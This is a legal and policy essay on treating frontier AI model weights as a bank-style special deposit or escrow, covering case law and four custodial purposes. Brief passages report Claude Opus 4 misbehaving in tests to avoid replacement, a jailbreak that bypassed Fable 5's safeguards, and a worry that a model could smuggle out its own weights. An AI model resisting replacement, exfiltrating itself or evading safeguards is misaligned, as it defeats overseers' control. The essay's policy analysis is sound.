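# Special deposits as a model for placing frontier AI model weights with a neutral custodian

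## What a special deposit is, and what model weights are

A special deposit is property that someone leaves with a bank for safekeeping. The depositor still owns it, and the bank may not use it and must return the identical property, such as the same gold bars or sealed packet of bonds. With an ordinary bank account, the money becomes the bank's own, and the bank promises to repay the customer an equal sum. The difference matters most when a bank fails, because the owner of a special deposit can reclaim it, while account holders divide whatever is left.

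AI developers might want to leave their models' weights with a neutral custodian on similar terms. The weights are a very large file of numbers that makes up most of a trained model, and anyone who has that file and the right software can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and its weights are among its developer's most valuable possessions. A custodian could hold them so that, for example, a customer could still get the model if the developer collapsed, but would not hold a copy before then. Over centuries, judges have worked out how one party can hold a valuable thing for another without becoming its owner, and much of that law concerns banks.

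### Deposits the bank owns and deposits it does not

The leading American case arose from a dispute over depreciated paper money. In the spring of 1861, the Fulton Bank of New York sent two promissory notes, for $2,000 and $1,037, to the Marine Bank in Chicago for collection. Chicago's currency then consisted of Illinois bank bills, which traded five to ten percent below face value. The Marine Bank collected on both notes in those bills, mixed the bills with its other money, used them in its daily business and credited the Fulton Bank's account. About a year later, the Fulton Bank asked for its money. The Illinois bills had by then fallen to half their face value, and the Marine Bank offered to pay in those bills.

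Justice Miller rejected the offer in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marine Bank v. Fulton Bank* (1864). He wrote that anyone who was not a banker would probably have locked the bills in a safe, handed over the identical bills on demand, and owed nothing more. The Marine Bank protested that a bank cannot keep one client's money apart from the rest. Miller answered that bankers took in small packages of valuables on special deposit every day, and that a strip of paper around the bills with the owner's name on it would have kept them separate. But neither bank had wanted the bills kept separate. Both understood that the Marine Bank would credit an account and use the money, so the money became the Marine Bank's when it arrived.

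Later courts kept quoting the rule that Miller drew from this, which divides bank deposits into two classes. In a special deposit, the bank becomes a bailee, meaning it possesses goods that another party still owns (the relationship is a bailment). In a general deposit, the depositor "parts with the title to his money, and loans it to the banker", who agrees to refund the same amount on demand, so the depositor becomes a creditor. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the rule twenty years later in *Phoenix Bank v. Risley*, which also concerned money that one bank had collected for another. English law had taken the same position by 1848, when Lord Cottenham explained in *Foley v. Hill* that a banker owns the cash his customers hand in, may speculate with it, and owes them only an equal sum.

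The general deposit was better for the depositor here. The Marine Bank owed a debt fixed by what the bills were worth when it took them in, so the bank bore the fall in their value. If it had wrapped the bills in the strip of paper, the Fulton Bank would have received the same bundle back, worth half its face value. A special deposit protects the thing deposited but not its value. This applies fairly directly to weights, because a leading model can be an ordinary one a year or two later, and a custodian that returned it intact would have fulfilled its duty.

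Roman law tied ownership and risk together in much the same way. *The Institutes of Justinian*, a sixth-century law textbook, distinguishes a loan for consumption (*mutuum*) from a deposit for custody (*depositum*). Wine, grain or coin lent for consumption becomes the borrower's property. The borrower must return things of the same kind and quality, even if the originals are lost to fire or shipwreck. A custodian must return the very thing deposited and, in Justinian's version, is not liable even for carelessness, because a person who trusts a careless friend has nobody else to blame. A general deposit is in substance a *mutuum*, and a special deposit is a *depositum*. English judges borrowed from the Roman categories, most famously in *Coggs v. Bernard* (1703). *Deposits Part 3*, a chapter of a common-law treatise, cites both that case and the Roman Digest, and states the duty to return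 the identical thing in as nearly as possible the same condition.

Some money fits neither class neatly because the customer deposits it for one stated purpose. Courts call this a specific deposit, or a deposit for a specific purpose. *Montagu v. Pacific Bank* (1897) is a clear example. On June 20, 1893, the London bankers Samuel Montagu & Co. cabled the Pacific Bank in San Francisco to pay $5,000 to a bank in Seattle for the account of William Cochrane. The same day, they put $5,000 into the Pacific Bank's account in New York to cover the payment. The Pacific Bank closed two days later without having paid the Seattle bank anything. Judge Morrow found that the bank had received the money only to make that payment and that the deposit was "in the nature of a bailment". Montagu recovered all $5,000, while the general creditors shared what was left in proportion to their claims. The decree did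 not cover the firm's ordinary balance of $3,902.15 at the bank.

In the same decade, the Bank of Blackwell, a small Oklahoma bank, sent $400 in currency to another, the Bank of Kildare, to meet a draft that Blackwell had drawn on it. Kildare failed before the holder of the draft got any good money for it. Blackwell had to cover the loss and asked for its $400 back in full. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma refused in *Bank of Blackwell v. Dean* (1900). An earlier letter from Blackwell's cashier showed that he had more currency than he needed and supposed that Kildare was short of it. The court asked how the arrangement could have benefited Kildare if it had to lay the notes away in a drawer. The difference from Montagu's case is small, since Montagu's money also went into an ordinary account, but Montagu had an express instruction, whereas Blackwell had only a habit of dealing that made sense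 if Kildare could spend the cash and not otherwise.

### What it takes to make a deposit special

Blackwell also lost because the burden of proof was on the depositor. Courts presume that a deposit made in the ordinary course of business is general unless the depositor proves otherwise. Neither the depositor's good intentions nor a label is enough to prove it.

Naming a bank account for a particular purpose does not by itself make it a special deposit. A Masonic association in Owosso, Michigan, raised a fund to pay off its temple and deposited it with local banks under names such as "Masonic Temple Building Trustee Fund". It also appointed directors of the banks as its trustees. In *Owosso Masonic Temple Ass'n v. State Savings Bank* (1935), the Michigan Supreme Court still treated the accounts as general deposits. For a special deposit, both sides must intend that the bank will hold the money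 only for the stated purpose and keep it apart, and the two banks in the case had signed no such agreement. The plan also had the banks paying four percent interest. They could pay that only by investing the money, which they could do only if they owned it, so the court called the association "a creditor, not an owner".

Judges can apply this strictly, as a more recent bank failure shows. A New York lawyer, Bonnie Nachamie, kept her clients' money in a trust account at Guardian Bank. When regulators closed Guardian in June 1989, the account held $197,211.68, of which $168,700 belonged to one client, Peoples Westchester Savings Bank. In *Peoples Westchester Savings Bank v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1992), the Second Circuit majority held that the deposit was not special even though Guardian knew the money was not Nachamie's. Nothing in the account papers required Guardian to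 segregate the funds. Guardian also paid interest, which the majority took as strong evidence of a general deposit, since a bank would hardly pay for money it could not use. Peoples Westchester, which had also taken over the smaller clients' claims, received the insured $128,511.68 and had to claim the remaining $68,700 alongside Guardian's other creditors.

Judge Altimari dissented, pointing out that New York law required banks to pay interest on this type of lawyer's account, so the interest was not evidence of what the parties had intended. He seems right about that, but a depositor has to plan around the majority's rule, under which the bank's agreement to keep property separate matters much more than its knowledge that the property belongs to someone else.

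One such agreement, the contract in *Merrill Lynch Mortgage Capital, Inc. v. Federal Deposit Insurance* (2003), bound Superior Bank to hold mortgage payments "separate and apart from any of its own funds and general assets", in accounts titled in trust for Merrill Lynch. This arrangement is usually called segregated custody, which means that the custodian keeps a client's property apart from its own and from other clients'. Sometimes a statute requires it. The Michigan Legislature's *Savings Bank Act* (1996) requires a savings bank that acts as a trustee to segregate the assets it holds in that role from its general assets and to keep separate books for them.

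The same money can change class without moving if the terms on which it is held change. In *Van Wagoner v. Buckley* (1912), a New York Appellate Division case, two people claimed a dead woman's account of $3,600.26 at the Carnegie Trust Company. The company asked to drop out of the dispute, and in December 1908 a judge allowed it to do so on condition that it kept the sum, less ten dollars in costs, subject to the court's order. This turned the company's debt into a special deposit, which it held as bailee. When the state's Superintendent of Banks later took over the company and its assets, the fund did not pass to him, because it had never become the company's property.

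### What happens when the bank fails

Specially deposited gold does not belong on a bank's balance sheet, which lists what the bank owns and what it owes. The bank does not own the gold, so a receiver (the official who winds up a failed bank) cannot sell it to pay creditors. The bank must hand over the gold itself rather than a sum of money, so it neither gains nor loses when the price of gold changes. As the Michigan Supreme Court noted, the bank is liable for the loss of a special deposit only if it was negligent.

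Ignoring deposit insurance, suppose a bank fails owing its general depositors 100, and its assets sell for only 66. Another customer has left gold worth 20 in the vault. If the gold is a special deposit, the customer gets all of it back, and the general depositors each recover 66 percent of their claims. If the gold was a general deposit, it became the bank's property when the customer handed it over. The receiver then has 86 to divide among claims of 120, so each depositor recovers about 71.7 percent, and the gold's former owner gets about 14.3.

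| | Gold as a special deposit | Gold as a general deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Assets to divide | 66 | 86 |
| Claims on them | 100 | 120 |
| Paid on each claim | 66% | about 71.7% |
| Gold's owner receives | 20 | about 14.3 |
| Other depositors receive | 66 | about 71.7 |

The judges hold that the gold was never in the pool, so nobody loses when it is returned. If one thinks it should have been in the pool, the 5.7 that the owner saves is a loss to the other depositors. This arithmetic probably explains the presumption, because after a failure every depositor would like to have been a special one. If courts accepted vague evidence, there would soon be nothing left for the rest.

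The example also assumes that the gold is still in the vault. Once a bank has mixed or spent a deposit, the owner has to trace it. In *Montagu* both sides accepted that the Pacific Bank had held more than $5,000 in its vaults from the day before the cable until it closed, and Judge Morrow allowed the claim without requiring the claimant to identify particular coins. Tracing sometimes fails. The New York City Bar Association's *Support for the Uniform Special Deposits Act* (2024) describes a case where a bank had collected a check by netting it against its other obligations at a clearing house, leaving no traceable proceeds. The same document explains that modern cases no longer require a bank to keep the actual notes, provided it has agreed to hold the amount in trust or otherwise segregated from its business.

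"Special deposit" has an older, common-law meaning and a newer, statutory one. The newer meaning comes from the Uniform Special Deposits Act, a model statute available to American states since 2023. New York enacted its version on December 5, 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY A05345* (2025). Under the text in FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Banking Law*, a statutory special deposit consists of funds in a bank, in a government-recognized currency, for at least two beneficiaries, with a stated purpose and subject to a contingency. Once the bank determines that the contingency has occurred, it owes the beneficiary a debt, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *CSG includes two uniform acts as shared state legislation*. A common-law special deposit avoids creating such a debt. The statute protects the payment from the depositor's creditors and from the bank's own claims against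 the depositor, but the New York City Bar Association says it gives no priority if the bank fails. It also excludes safe deposits and the safekeeping of physical assets. Model weights could not qualify under the statute because they are not money, so the special deposit that might serve as a model for them is the common-law one.

### Model weights

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they take up far more storage space than the software that does the arithmetic. They start out more or less random. During training, software compares the model's predictions with real text, slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words and pieces of words.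 Further rounds of training then shape how the model answers questions or carries out tasks. Nearly all of the model's abilities are stored in the final values of the weights, though nobody can identify those abilities by reading the numbers.

Engineers also call weights parameters, and a common format stores each one in two bytes. In that format, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. The trillion is only illustrative, because the companies with the strongest models generally do not publish their sizes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model with 400 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 800 gigabytes, and anyone may download them. The model uses only 13 billion parameters to process any one token, the word piece that models read, but different tokens use different parameters, so the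 file has to contain them all.

Model weights are small relative to their value. Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized solid-state drive, and a 10-gigabit network connection running at full speed can transfer them in about 27 minutes. Training them may have occupied a large data center for months.

If a thief takes gold from a vault, the next person to look will notice that it is missing. Model weights are stored in files, which can exist in any number of places at once, so a thief can copy them without removing anything. The custodian's copy will still be intact after the theft and when it is returned to the developer. Most of the differences between holding weights and holding gold in custody follow from this.

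Unlike a bank that gives back a gold bar, a custodian that gives back a file still has it unless it also deletes every copy, and the depositor has no simple way to check that it did. The bank cases often depend on whether the bank was allowed to use the money, and a bank that spends a special deposit will sooner or later be unable to return it in full. A custodian, however, could run a deposited model every night for its own profit and still return exactly what it received.

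On the other hand, mixing hardly matters for model weights. Judges worried about money that lost its identity among other money, but a file stays identifiable when it is stored beside other files. Loss also matters less, because the developer can keep a copy, which a depositor of gold cannot do. A separate legal difficulty is whether a file can be the subject of a bailment at all, because bailment depends on the holder taking possession of something.

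The strip of paper that would have satisfied Justice Miller is not enough for model weights, though several newer tools serve some of the same functions. The developer would normally be the depositor and the neutral holder the custodian.

Escrow is a three-party arrangement in which the holder must hand over a deposit once events named in the agreement, called release conditions, occur. The agreement also names a beneficiary, who may receive the deposit or the use of it even though someone else deposited it. A plain special deposit, by contrast, goes back to its owner.

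Encryption scrambles a file so that it is useless to anyone without the secret key. The Oklahoma judges wrote in 1900 that a bank may not open a sealed deposit it receives. Encrypting the weights would make it nearly impossible for a custodian without the key to break that rule. But running the model ordinarily requires decrypting the weights somewhere, and encryption does not protect them while the model runs.

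A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, often 32 bytes long, which in practice changes if any part of the file changes. If the developer records the hash on the day of deposit, anyone can later check that the returned file is identical to the one deposited. A hash is the nearest thing to Miller's label, but his strip of paper would have marked a single bundle of bills, while a hash matches every exact copy of the file, including a stolen one. It also fails to match copies that are nearly as good. For example, rounding each weight from two bytes to one halves the file's size and completely changes its hash, but the resulting model may run almost as well as the original.

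Attestation is signed evidence from a chip about which hardware and software is running. A developer could use it to check remotely that a custodian's machine decrypts the weights only inside a program both have approved. The check is only as reliable as the chip's defenses and its maker's honesty. It also covers only the machine that produces it, so it would not reveal a second copy of the weights on another machine.

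## Deciding what the deposit is for and who may claim it

A customer who leaves a sealed packet at a bank does not have to explain why, since nobody else has a claim on it. An escrow agreement must specify who else may claim the deposit and after what event. The depositor normally cannot withdraw the deposit while the beneficiary may still become entitled to it.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. The Carnegie Trust Company held its special deposit for whichever of two claimants a court would choose, but a judge set that condition. A developer and a custodian would have to write their own conditions, and the right ones depend on why the developer is handing over the weights. Four purposes seem worth considering: preserving retired models, keeping a service going for customers and allied states, locking away a dangerous model, and letting states check each other's promises.

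### Preserving retired models

Developers retire old models because keeping each one available to the public costs money. On November 4, 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of the models it retires. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* covers every model the company has released publicly and every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

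Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some users prefer an older model, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to plead for its survival by ethical means, but it misbehaved when testers left it no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic hopes models will find retirement less alarming if it does not mean deletion. The last and most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to keep the record with the weights.

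Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, but it keeps the files itself and has not deposited them with anyone. A custodian would matter most when that promise ends. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise but pointed out that it makes the models' fate depend on the company's. Mowshowitz thought it would be practical for Anthropic to arrange for others to take over the weights and hold them until they were safe to publish. Several people wanted the company to publish them immediately, which Mowshowitz called unreasonable because it would give away trade secrets.

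Suppose Anthropic left its retired models with a national library. While the company existed, this could be an ordinary special deposit. If the company went bankrupt, a buyer would probably acquire the weights and might have no interest in keeping them. The agreement would therefore have to name a successor, such as a research institute, that could claim the weights once the company ceased to exist. This would make the arrangement an escrow with a single release condition. The models could not enforce the agreement, so the successor would also have to care enough to claim them.

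The successor might want to run the models as well as store them. Janus, a pseudonymous writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that Anthropic could delegate the running of old models to "some trusted third party" if it did not want to pay for this itself. This is a much bigger job than safekeeping, because the third party would need suitable hardware and staff. It would also need permission to use the deposit, which a bank holding a special deposit does not have. Storage alone is cheap. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the moral status of AI systems, reports three chatbots' estimates that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost less than $100 a year. The chatbots guessed that preserving all the hardware the model runs on would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much.

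A single stored copy is enough for users and researchers, provided that the custodian also keeps the software needed to run it. It is less clear whether the copy would benefit the model itself. The essay compares weights to DNA. If someone kept your DNA after your death and used it to create people who led happy lives, you would not have survived as one of them. Unlike DNA, weights encode a model's psychology, but the essay suggests that this is probably still not enough for the model to survive. A person in a distant galaxy who happened to share both your genes and your psychology would not be you either.

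If what matters morally is a particular machine running the model, or a particular conversation, then storing one file preserves very little of it. The essay tentatively suggests keeping the original hardware on which the weights first ran, because every later copy descends from it. A custodian who did so would again have the old duty to return the identical thing, which otherwise has little point for a file. The essay still maintains that Anthropic's promise sets a good precedent for treating AI systems considerately and for avoiding irreversible steps. These doubts also don't affect the reasons that concern users and research.

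The mathematician Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, thought that Anthropic should not have made the promise. He imagined people discovering that a model already in use for some time was extremely good at, say, designing biological weapons. As long as the weights existed, an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related one could smuggle them out. He also rejected the argument about models that resist shutdown. If a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI, he argued, it should not have built that AI.

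*Model weight preservation* calls the worry about dangerous models fairly compelling and favors a promise with safety exceptions, which might also be easier to believe than an absolute one. In a deposit agreement, the exception could be a duty to delete the weights on instruction. Choosing who may give that instruction would be hard, since a buyer who only wanted to save money could call any older model dangerous.

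### Continuity for customers and allied states

A hospital that uses a commercial model for its paperwork has a more ordinary worry, that the model's developer will go out of business. Escrow suits this case well, with the developer's failure as the release condition. In June 2026, customers found out that a financially healthy developer can also stop providing service overnight.

On June 2, Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program, to European organizations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey in *Access is Not Safety*. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, it received a US export control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign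 employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls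 on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Foreign governments paid more attention to America's power to cut off their access than to the vulnerabilities. The think tank CEPA quoted Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, as saying that Europe could not keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the order reportedly cut off even Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models. That essay asks what assurance America's partners have that it will not withdraw the technology they build on. They had little assurance. The legal site Lawfare had already noted that the White House's science office offered no guarantee of uninterrupted access to the most advanced American AI.

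People have suggested various remedies. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Microsoft had earlier promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services there. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to pool their resources to build frontier models. Members would then have guaranteed access to their own models and would not need a custodian, but Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held during the shutdown, considers a bargain in which the United States assures access in exchange for commitments on safety and security. But according to the memo, many countries do not currently trust American assurances.

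An escrow could supply some of what is missing, because a beneficiary with a claim on a deposit relies less on the supplier's goodwill. Suppose that at the time of the June order, a custodian had held the weights of Fable 5 for a group of European hospitals, with instructions to release them if Anthropic cut off service. The interruption lasted 18 days, but the hospitals would have kept the weights permanently. If the agreement had required a 30-day interruption first, they would have received nothing. It would make more sense for the custodian to run the model for the hospitals during the interruption and stop when normal service returned. The hospitals would then have a claim to use the model, but would never receive the weights.

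There is another reason to let a claimant use the model without releasing its weights. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Some of those safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A hospital that received Fable's weights would therefore also have the model behind Mythos, which Anthropic had entrusted only to selected partners, and could run it without the screening programs.

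An American custodian could have received the same kind of order as Anthropic. A custodian in Europe would have needed the weights in advance, and export law may restrict sending them there. American customers might have had the best prospects. The order did not target them, and they lost service only because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by citizenship. A custodian that served a single electricity company, which knows its employees' citizenship, could perhaps have continued service.

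The custodian's location alone would not reassure allied states, because they fear that the depositor's government will change its mind. That government is not normally a party to an escrow between a developer and its customers, so it would have to agree in advance not to block a release. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* argues that America should not bind itself to supply a country that later becomes an adversary. This is reasonable, but if Washington alone decides who has become an adversary, the escrow gives allies little more than Washington's promise. For allies to rely on the release condition, someone other than Washington would have to judge whether the exception applied.

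### Keeping a dangerous model out of use

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the three options that the report says staff are debating: keeping future frontier models for internal use, offering narrower products with limited outside access, or no longer training more powerful models.

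Under any of these options, the developer still has the weights and could release them later, perhaps because a competitor had pulled ahead or new managers had taken over. Anthropic's preservation promise complicates this because it covers models in significant internal use. If staff had relied heavily on a model before judging it too dangerous to release, the company would already have promised to keep it.

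A developer that wanted to bind itself could deposit the weights with a custodian and give up the right to reclaim them. A reader's comment on Haggstrom's essay sketches a similar arrangement. The weights would go into an offline, maximum-security facility where safety researchers could study them for a time, and a date might be set for permanent deletion. Nobody could claim the file itself, although approved researchers could use it on the premises. If the parties wanted to allow a later release, they could make it depend on a safety review by people whom the developer did not choose.

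The most basic rule of a special deposit is that the owner can have the property back on demand, but the custodian of the weights would have to refuse the owner, possibly for years and possibly when the owner is desperate. An ordinary escrow does not quite fit either. Its beneficiary usually wants the deposit and will sue a custodian that gives it back too soon, but here the beneficiaries are members of the public, who want nothing released. The agreement would have to give somebody, such as a regulator, the right to enforce the refusal on their behalf.

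The bigger problem is that the developer could keep a copy. This does no harm if the deposit is meant to preserve the model, but it defeats the purpose if the deposit is meant to stop the developer from running it. The developer would have to delete every other copy, including backups, compressed versions and snapshots saved during training, and the custodian would need some evidence that it had done so. Even then, the developer could use its training data, software and experience to train a similar model. The deposit would make it expensive for the developer to change its mind and would delay its return to running such a model, perhaps by the months that a new training run takes.

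Deletion also forces the developer to train again, and it leaves a thief nothing to steal from the custodian. Custody is better only if someone has a good reason to want the weights later, for research or because better safeguards might make the model usable. For a model as dangerous as the one Häggström describes, deletion looks like the safer choice unless the research is very valuable.

### Making commitments between states checkable

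In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose an escrow between states that would hold money and computer chips rather than weights. They worry that America's adversaries might start a war to stop the United States from gaining overwhelming power through AI. To reassure them, the United States could promise not to use such power to threaten their survival, and hand valuable resources to an independent third party. The United States would lose those resources if it broke the promise. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think it far from obvious that the United States should agree to it.

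They see three difficulties. An aggressive government could wait to attack until it got its resources back. The amount is hard to set, because a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made rich. And a country strong enough to overwhelm its rivals might take the resources back by force. To address the problem of waiting, they propose placing AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction indefinitely. The United States could go on using the chips remotely, but the host might be able to seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

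Weights would make a poor substitute for the chips. Destroying a chip deprives its owner of it, but a government that has kept a copy of its weights loses nothing when the custodian destroys the deposited file. The custodian could instead threaten to give the weights to the rival, which would hurt the depositor because much of their value depends on others not having them. But the rival would then have a reason to provoke or invent a breach, and carrying out the threat would give a second state a powerful model in the middle of a crisis.

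Deposited weights seem more useful as evidence. If a state promises that its military model will refuse to help with certain kinds of attack, it could deposit the weights, and the other side could have a right to test them without seeing them. A small trial has already shown that two parties can share control in this way. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how OpenMined worked with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied confidential questions and answers about biology. OpenMined put both in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. Once everything was set up, the test took less than two hours.

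Those two parties were on good terms, but rival states would probably want an intermediary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the body that inspects nuclear facilities, to monitor how countries regulate frontier AI. States without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Such an agency could also have the right to test deposited models, on a fixed schedule or when another state complained. It would report the results but never receive the weights.

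For such tests, a copy is enough only if it matches the model the state uses. A government could deposit a well-behaved model and run a different one, so the inspectors would need to compare the deposit with what is running on the government's machines. Inspectors cannot verify some promises from any deposit. For example, a state that promises to have no model stronger than a certain level could deposit a weaker model and keep a stronger one elsewhere.

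The requirements compare as follows.

| Purpose | Depositor | Who may claim | Condition | Is a copy enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving retired models | Developer | The developer on demand, later a named successor | The developer ceases to exist | Yes for users and researchers, doubtful for the model's own welfare |
| Continuity of service | Developer, with its government's consent if the customer is foreign | Customer or allied state, preferably for use only | The developer fails, or an interruption outlasts a set period | Yes, with the software, hardware and safeguards to run it |
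| Keeping a dangerous model out of use | Developer, which gives up return on demand | Nobody, though researchers may study it on site | An independent safety review, or else deletion on a set date | No, it must be the only copy |
| Checking promises between states | A state or its developer | Another state or an agency, for test results only | A scheduled inspection or a complaint | Only if it matches the model in use |

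## Choosing a legal form that survives insolvency

Two insolvencies can disrupt a deposit of weights, whatever its purpose. The custodian may fail while it holds the weights, and its creditors will then look for anything they can sell. Or the developer may fail, and its creditors will then come ahead of a hospital or library that hoped to receive the model. A special deposit protects gold well if the custodian fails, but gives no protection if the depositor fails.

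For model weights, even the protection against the custodian's insolvency is in doubt, because it depends on bailment, and a bailee must possess the property. A bank can possess a gold bar or a bundle of bills, but the English Court of Appeal has held that a database cannot be possessed.

### Possession of a file

The case arose when Datateam, a magazine publisher, tried to end its contract with Your Response, the company that managed its subscriber database. Your Response refused to give Datateam access to the data until Datateam paid its outstanding fees. It claimed a lien over the database, the same right that lets a garage keep a car until the owner pays for repairs. It argued that the database existed physically on its servers and that it could keep everyone else out.

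The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014). According to Pinsent Masons' *Information held in electronic databases not property which can be possessed*, the judges accepted that a company can control electronic information but held that control is not possession. Lord Justice Floyd distinguished the information from the medium that stores it and from rights in it, such as copyright. The medium and the rights are property, but "the law has been reluctant to treat information itself as property".

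Lord Justice Davis worried that, in an insolvency, a lien over data could give one creditor rights that the others lacked. Lenders had drafted their security on the assumption that no such lien existed. Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens* notes that the court saw a powerful case for letting people possess digital material, but the court thought that Parliament should make the change.

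The ruling partly helps a developer, because a custodian that cannot possess weights cannot withhold them over an unpaid invoice, although it also cannot be their bailee.

Parliament has since changed the law, though not in the way that Your Response wanted. English law traditionally recognized two types of personal property, which A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets* illustrates with a bag of gold (a thing in possession) and a debt (a thing in action). Under the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing can be property even if it is neither of these. The Act has one operative sentence, which doesn't list what qualifies. The Law Commission, the law reform body on whose draft Parliament based the Act, explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that the courts will have to decide.

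Weights probably fall outside them. The Commission had crypto-tokens in mind, and its main test is whether a thing is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it interferes with another's. A bitcoin passes because the network stops its holder from spending it twice. Wiggin's *Let's make it official* lists milk quotas as meeting the Commission's criteria and digital files as failing them. Freshfields' *Law Commission publishes draft bill on digital assets as personal property* interprets the final draft of the bill the same way. Pinsent Masons reported that the Commission also doubts "pure information" will ever qualify.

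None of this binds a judge, and someone could argue that weights are more like a machine than like information, since nobody reads them to learn anything and their owner values them for what they do. In *Dixon v R* (2015), New Zealand's Supreme Court held that digital footage files were property for the purposes of the criminal statute, because people can identify them, value them and transfer them. The defendant, a bouncer, had taken a copy of security footage of an England rugby player in a Queenstown bar and tried to sell it. An English court would still have to overcome the objection that weights can be copied perfectly.

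American courts have given mixed answers under the tort of conversion, the wrongful taking or keeping of someone else's property. Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent for Nationwide, kept his customer records and personal emails on a computer system he leased from the company. When Nationwide ended the relationship in 2000, it took the system back and locked him out of his data. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2007), New York's highest court held that he could sue for conversion, since it should not matter whether a record is on paper or on a disk.

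Thyroff, however, had lost the use of his records. In *FMC Corp. v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1990), a television network had obtained copies of a defense contractor's documents. A federal appeals court reasoned that holding only a copy is usually not conversion, because it does not deprive the owner of anything. The court made an exception because the contractor had lost its originals. The network had to supply copies but could keep a set for itself.

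On this reasoning, a custodian would be liable for conversion if it refused to return a developer's only copy of a model, but probably not if it returned the file and secretly kept a duplicate. The tort therefore best fits the deposit of a dangerous model, because the developer is supposed to have deleted every other copy. In most other deposits, the developer has most reason to fear that the custodian will keep a duplicate, which conversion probably does not cover.

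Model weights do not qualify as "controllable electronic records" under Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most American commercial statutes. Article 12 dates from 2022, and most states have enacted it. It covers a record only if someone can enjoy substantially all of the record's benefit, has the exclusive power to stop others from enjoying it and to transfer control, and can show that they have these powers. Weights fail the exclusivity requirement because a second copy works as well as the first and no network exists to reject it. Encrypting the weights does not solve this, because people can copy the key too. A developer could issue a blockchain token to represent the weights, and the token would qualify, but other law would decide what rights in the weights came with it.

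### Four possible forms

The simplest way around the problem is to deposit a physical object. The developer encrypts the weights, copies them to a solid-state drive, seals the drive in a tamper-evident bag and hands over the bag. Because a drive is ordinary goods, English and American judges would recognize a bailment. The custodian would have to return the same drive and leave the seal unbroken. This kind of duty dates back to at least 1473, when English judges held that a carrier who broke open the bales in his charge and took the contents was a thief, even though he held the bales lawfully.

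The law protects the drive much better than it protects the weights stored on it. A custodian that got past the encryption, copied the weights and resealed the bag undetected could return the identical drive and still have the model. A sealed drive is also no use to a hospital that needs the custodian to run the model at a few hours' notice. Sealed storage suits retired models and dangerous ones, which can stay in a vault.

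A trust is more flexible. The trustee holds legal title to property but must use it for the benefit of others, and the trustee's own creditors cannot take it. A trust does not depend on possession, but it needs property as its subject. In England, the drive and any copyright would qualify, while the file's contents alone might not. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court observed in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be the subject of a trust, and the weights of an unpublished model are almost certainly a trade secret.

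Under a full trust, the developer gives up title to a very valuable asset. It would then need a license from the trustee to keep using its own model, and its investors might not like that. A smaller trust seems more realistic. The developer could transfer one encrypted copy, along with a limited right to run the model for the named beneficiaries, and keep everything else.

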